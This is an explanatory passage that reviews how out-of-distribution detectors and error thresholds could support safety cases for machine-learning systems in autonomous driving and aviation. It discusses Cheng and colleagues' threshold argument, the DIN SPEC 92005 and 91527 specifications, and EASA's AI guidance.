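Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, argue that a detector may not need to quantify uncertainty. Developers could fix the distance above which it rejects an input, then show that the model's error rate on accepted inputs is below a set limit. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, about 300 independent accepted inputs without an error would be enough. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, could use this result directly. Good calibration does not show that the error rate is below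 the limit, since a model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but wrong 30% of the time. Cheng and colleagues warn that pursuing calibration can lead to unnecessary engineering.

They set two requirements that developers can test separately. Every accepted input must lie inside the specified operational domain, and the detector must reject inputs about which the model is uncertain. Because a model can be overconfident, they suggest judging its certainty by whether its answer stays correct under small random changes to the input. To collect test data, they propose first running the system as driver assistance, for example across a fleet for a year. During that time, owners would drive in all kinds of conditions, including some outside the domain later specified for autonomous driving. They concede that a detector is unlikely to tell Munich from other German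 cities, and recommend defining the domain by features such as weather rather than by city.

The argument is sound for a system with one fallback and fairly constant costs. Testing a single cut-off takes far less data than checking a whole curve, and a cut-off on the distance works as well as the equivalent cut-off on a score that rises with distance. But the requirements count "uncertain" as a correct output, so a detector that rejected everything would meet them. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2020) describes a more complete aim, which is to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate small while limiting the number of inputs without a confident prediction.

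A single limit can also be too lenient where errors do more harm. Suppose the model is wrong on 8% of one tenth of the accepted inputs and on 0.5% of the rest. The average error rate is 1.25%, which is within a limit of 2%. Near the school, where the simple cost rule has a cut-off of 5%, the car should still reject that tenth. Developers could set a stricter threshold for schools and test it separately, but they would need enough data for every combination of place and fallback.

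### What standards and aviation guidance ask for

DIN SPEC 92005, the German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, covers runtime monitoring and out-of-distribution detection. The headings of its requirements and recommendations include statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence, situation awareness and system integration (DIN, 2024). None of the headings concerns cut-offs or the consequences of errors. According to *Q-SafeML*, the specification cites SafeML, but a SafeML monitor doesn't necessarily meet the requirements.

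A newer specification, DIN SPEC 91527, covers monitoring AI systems for performance loss not caused by an attacker. Its stated purpose is to define methods and metrics and explain when each is suitable (DIN, 2025). It lists 92 metrics, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the Wasserstein distance, the population stability index and the Brier score, but not the Cramér-von Mises, Anderson-Darling or Epps-Singleton measures. Developers record their choices on "Metric Cards" and "Monitoring Cards", which would at least document the distance and threshold behind an alarm.

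In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's current guidance for systems that assist or cooperate with people is Issue 2 of its concept paper, published in March 2024 (EASA, 2024). A proposed Issue 3, which EASA opened to ten weeks of comment, would extend the guidance to advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent. Binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025), and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step of the rulemaking process.

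According to Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, certification guidance requires a monitor to supervise environmental conditions during operation and check whether they match the training distribution. A yes-or-no monitor could do both, so their summary gives no reason to prefer a bounded score. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, note that developers must also prove they have covered the whole operational design domain without critical gaps. *CUBICS* could help find such gaps, because it assigns high uncertainty to situations with few cases. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about operation into evidence for a machine-learning component.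 Developers using a score would therefore have to justify its calibration and cut-off themselves.
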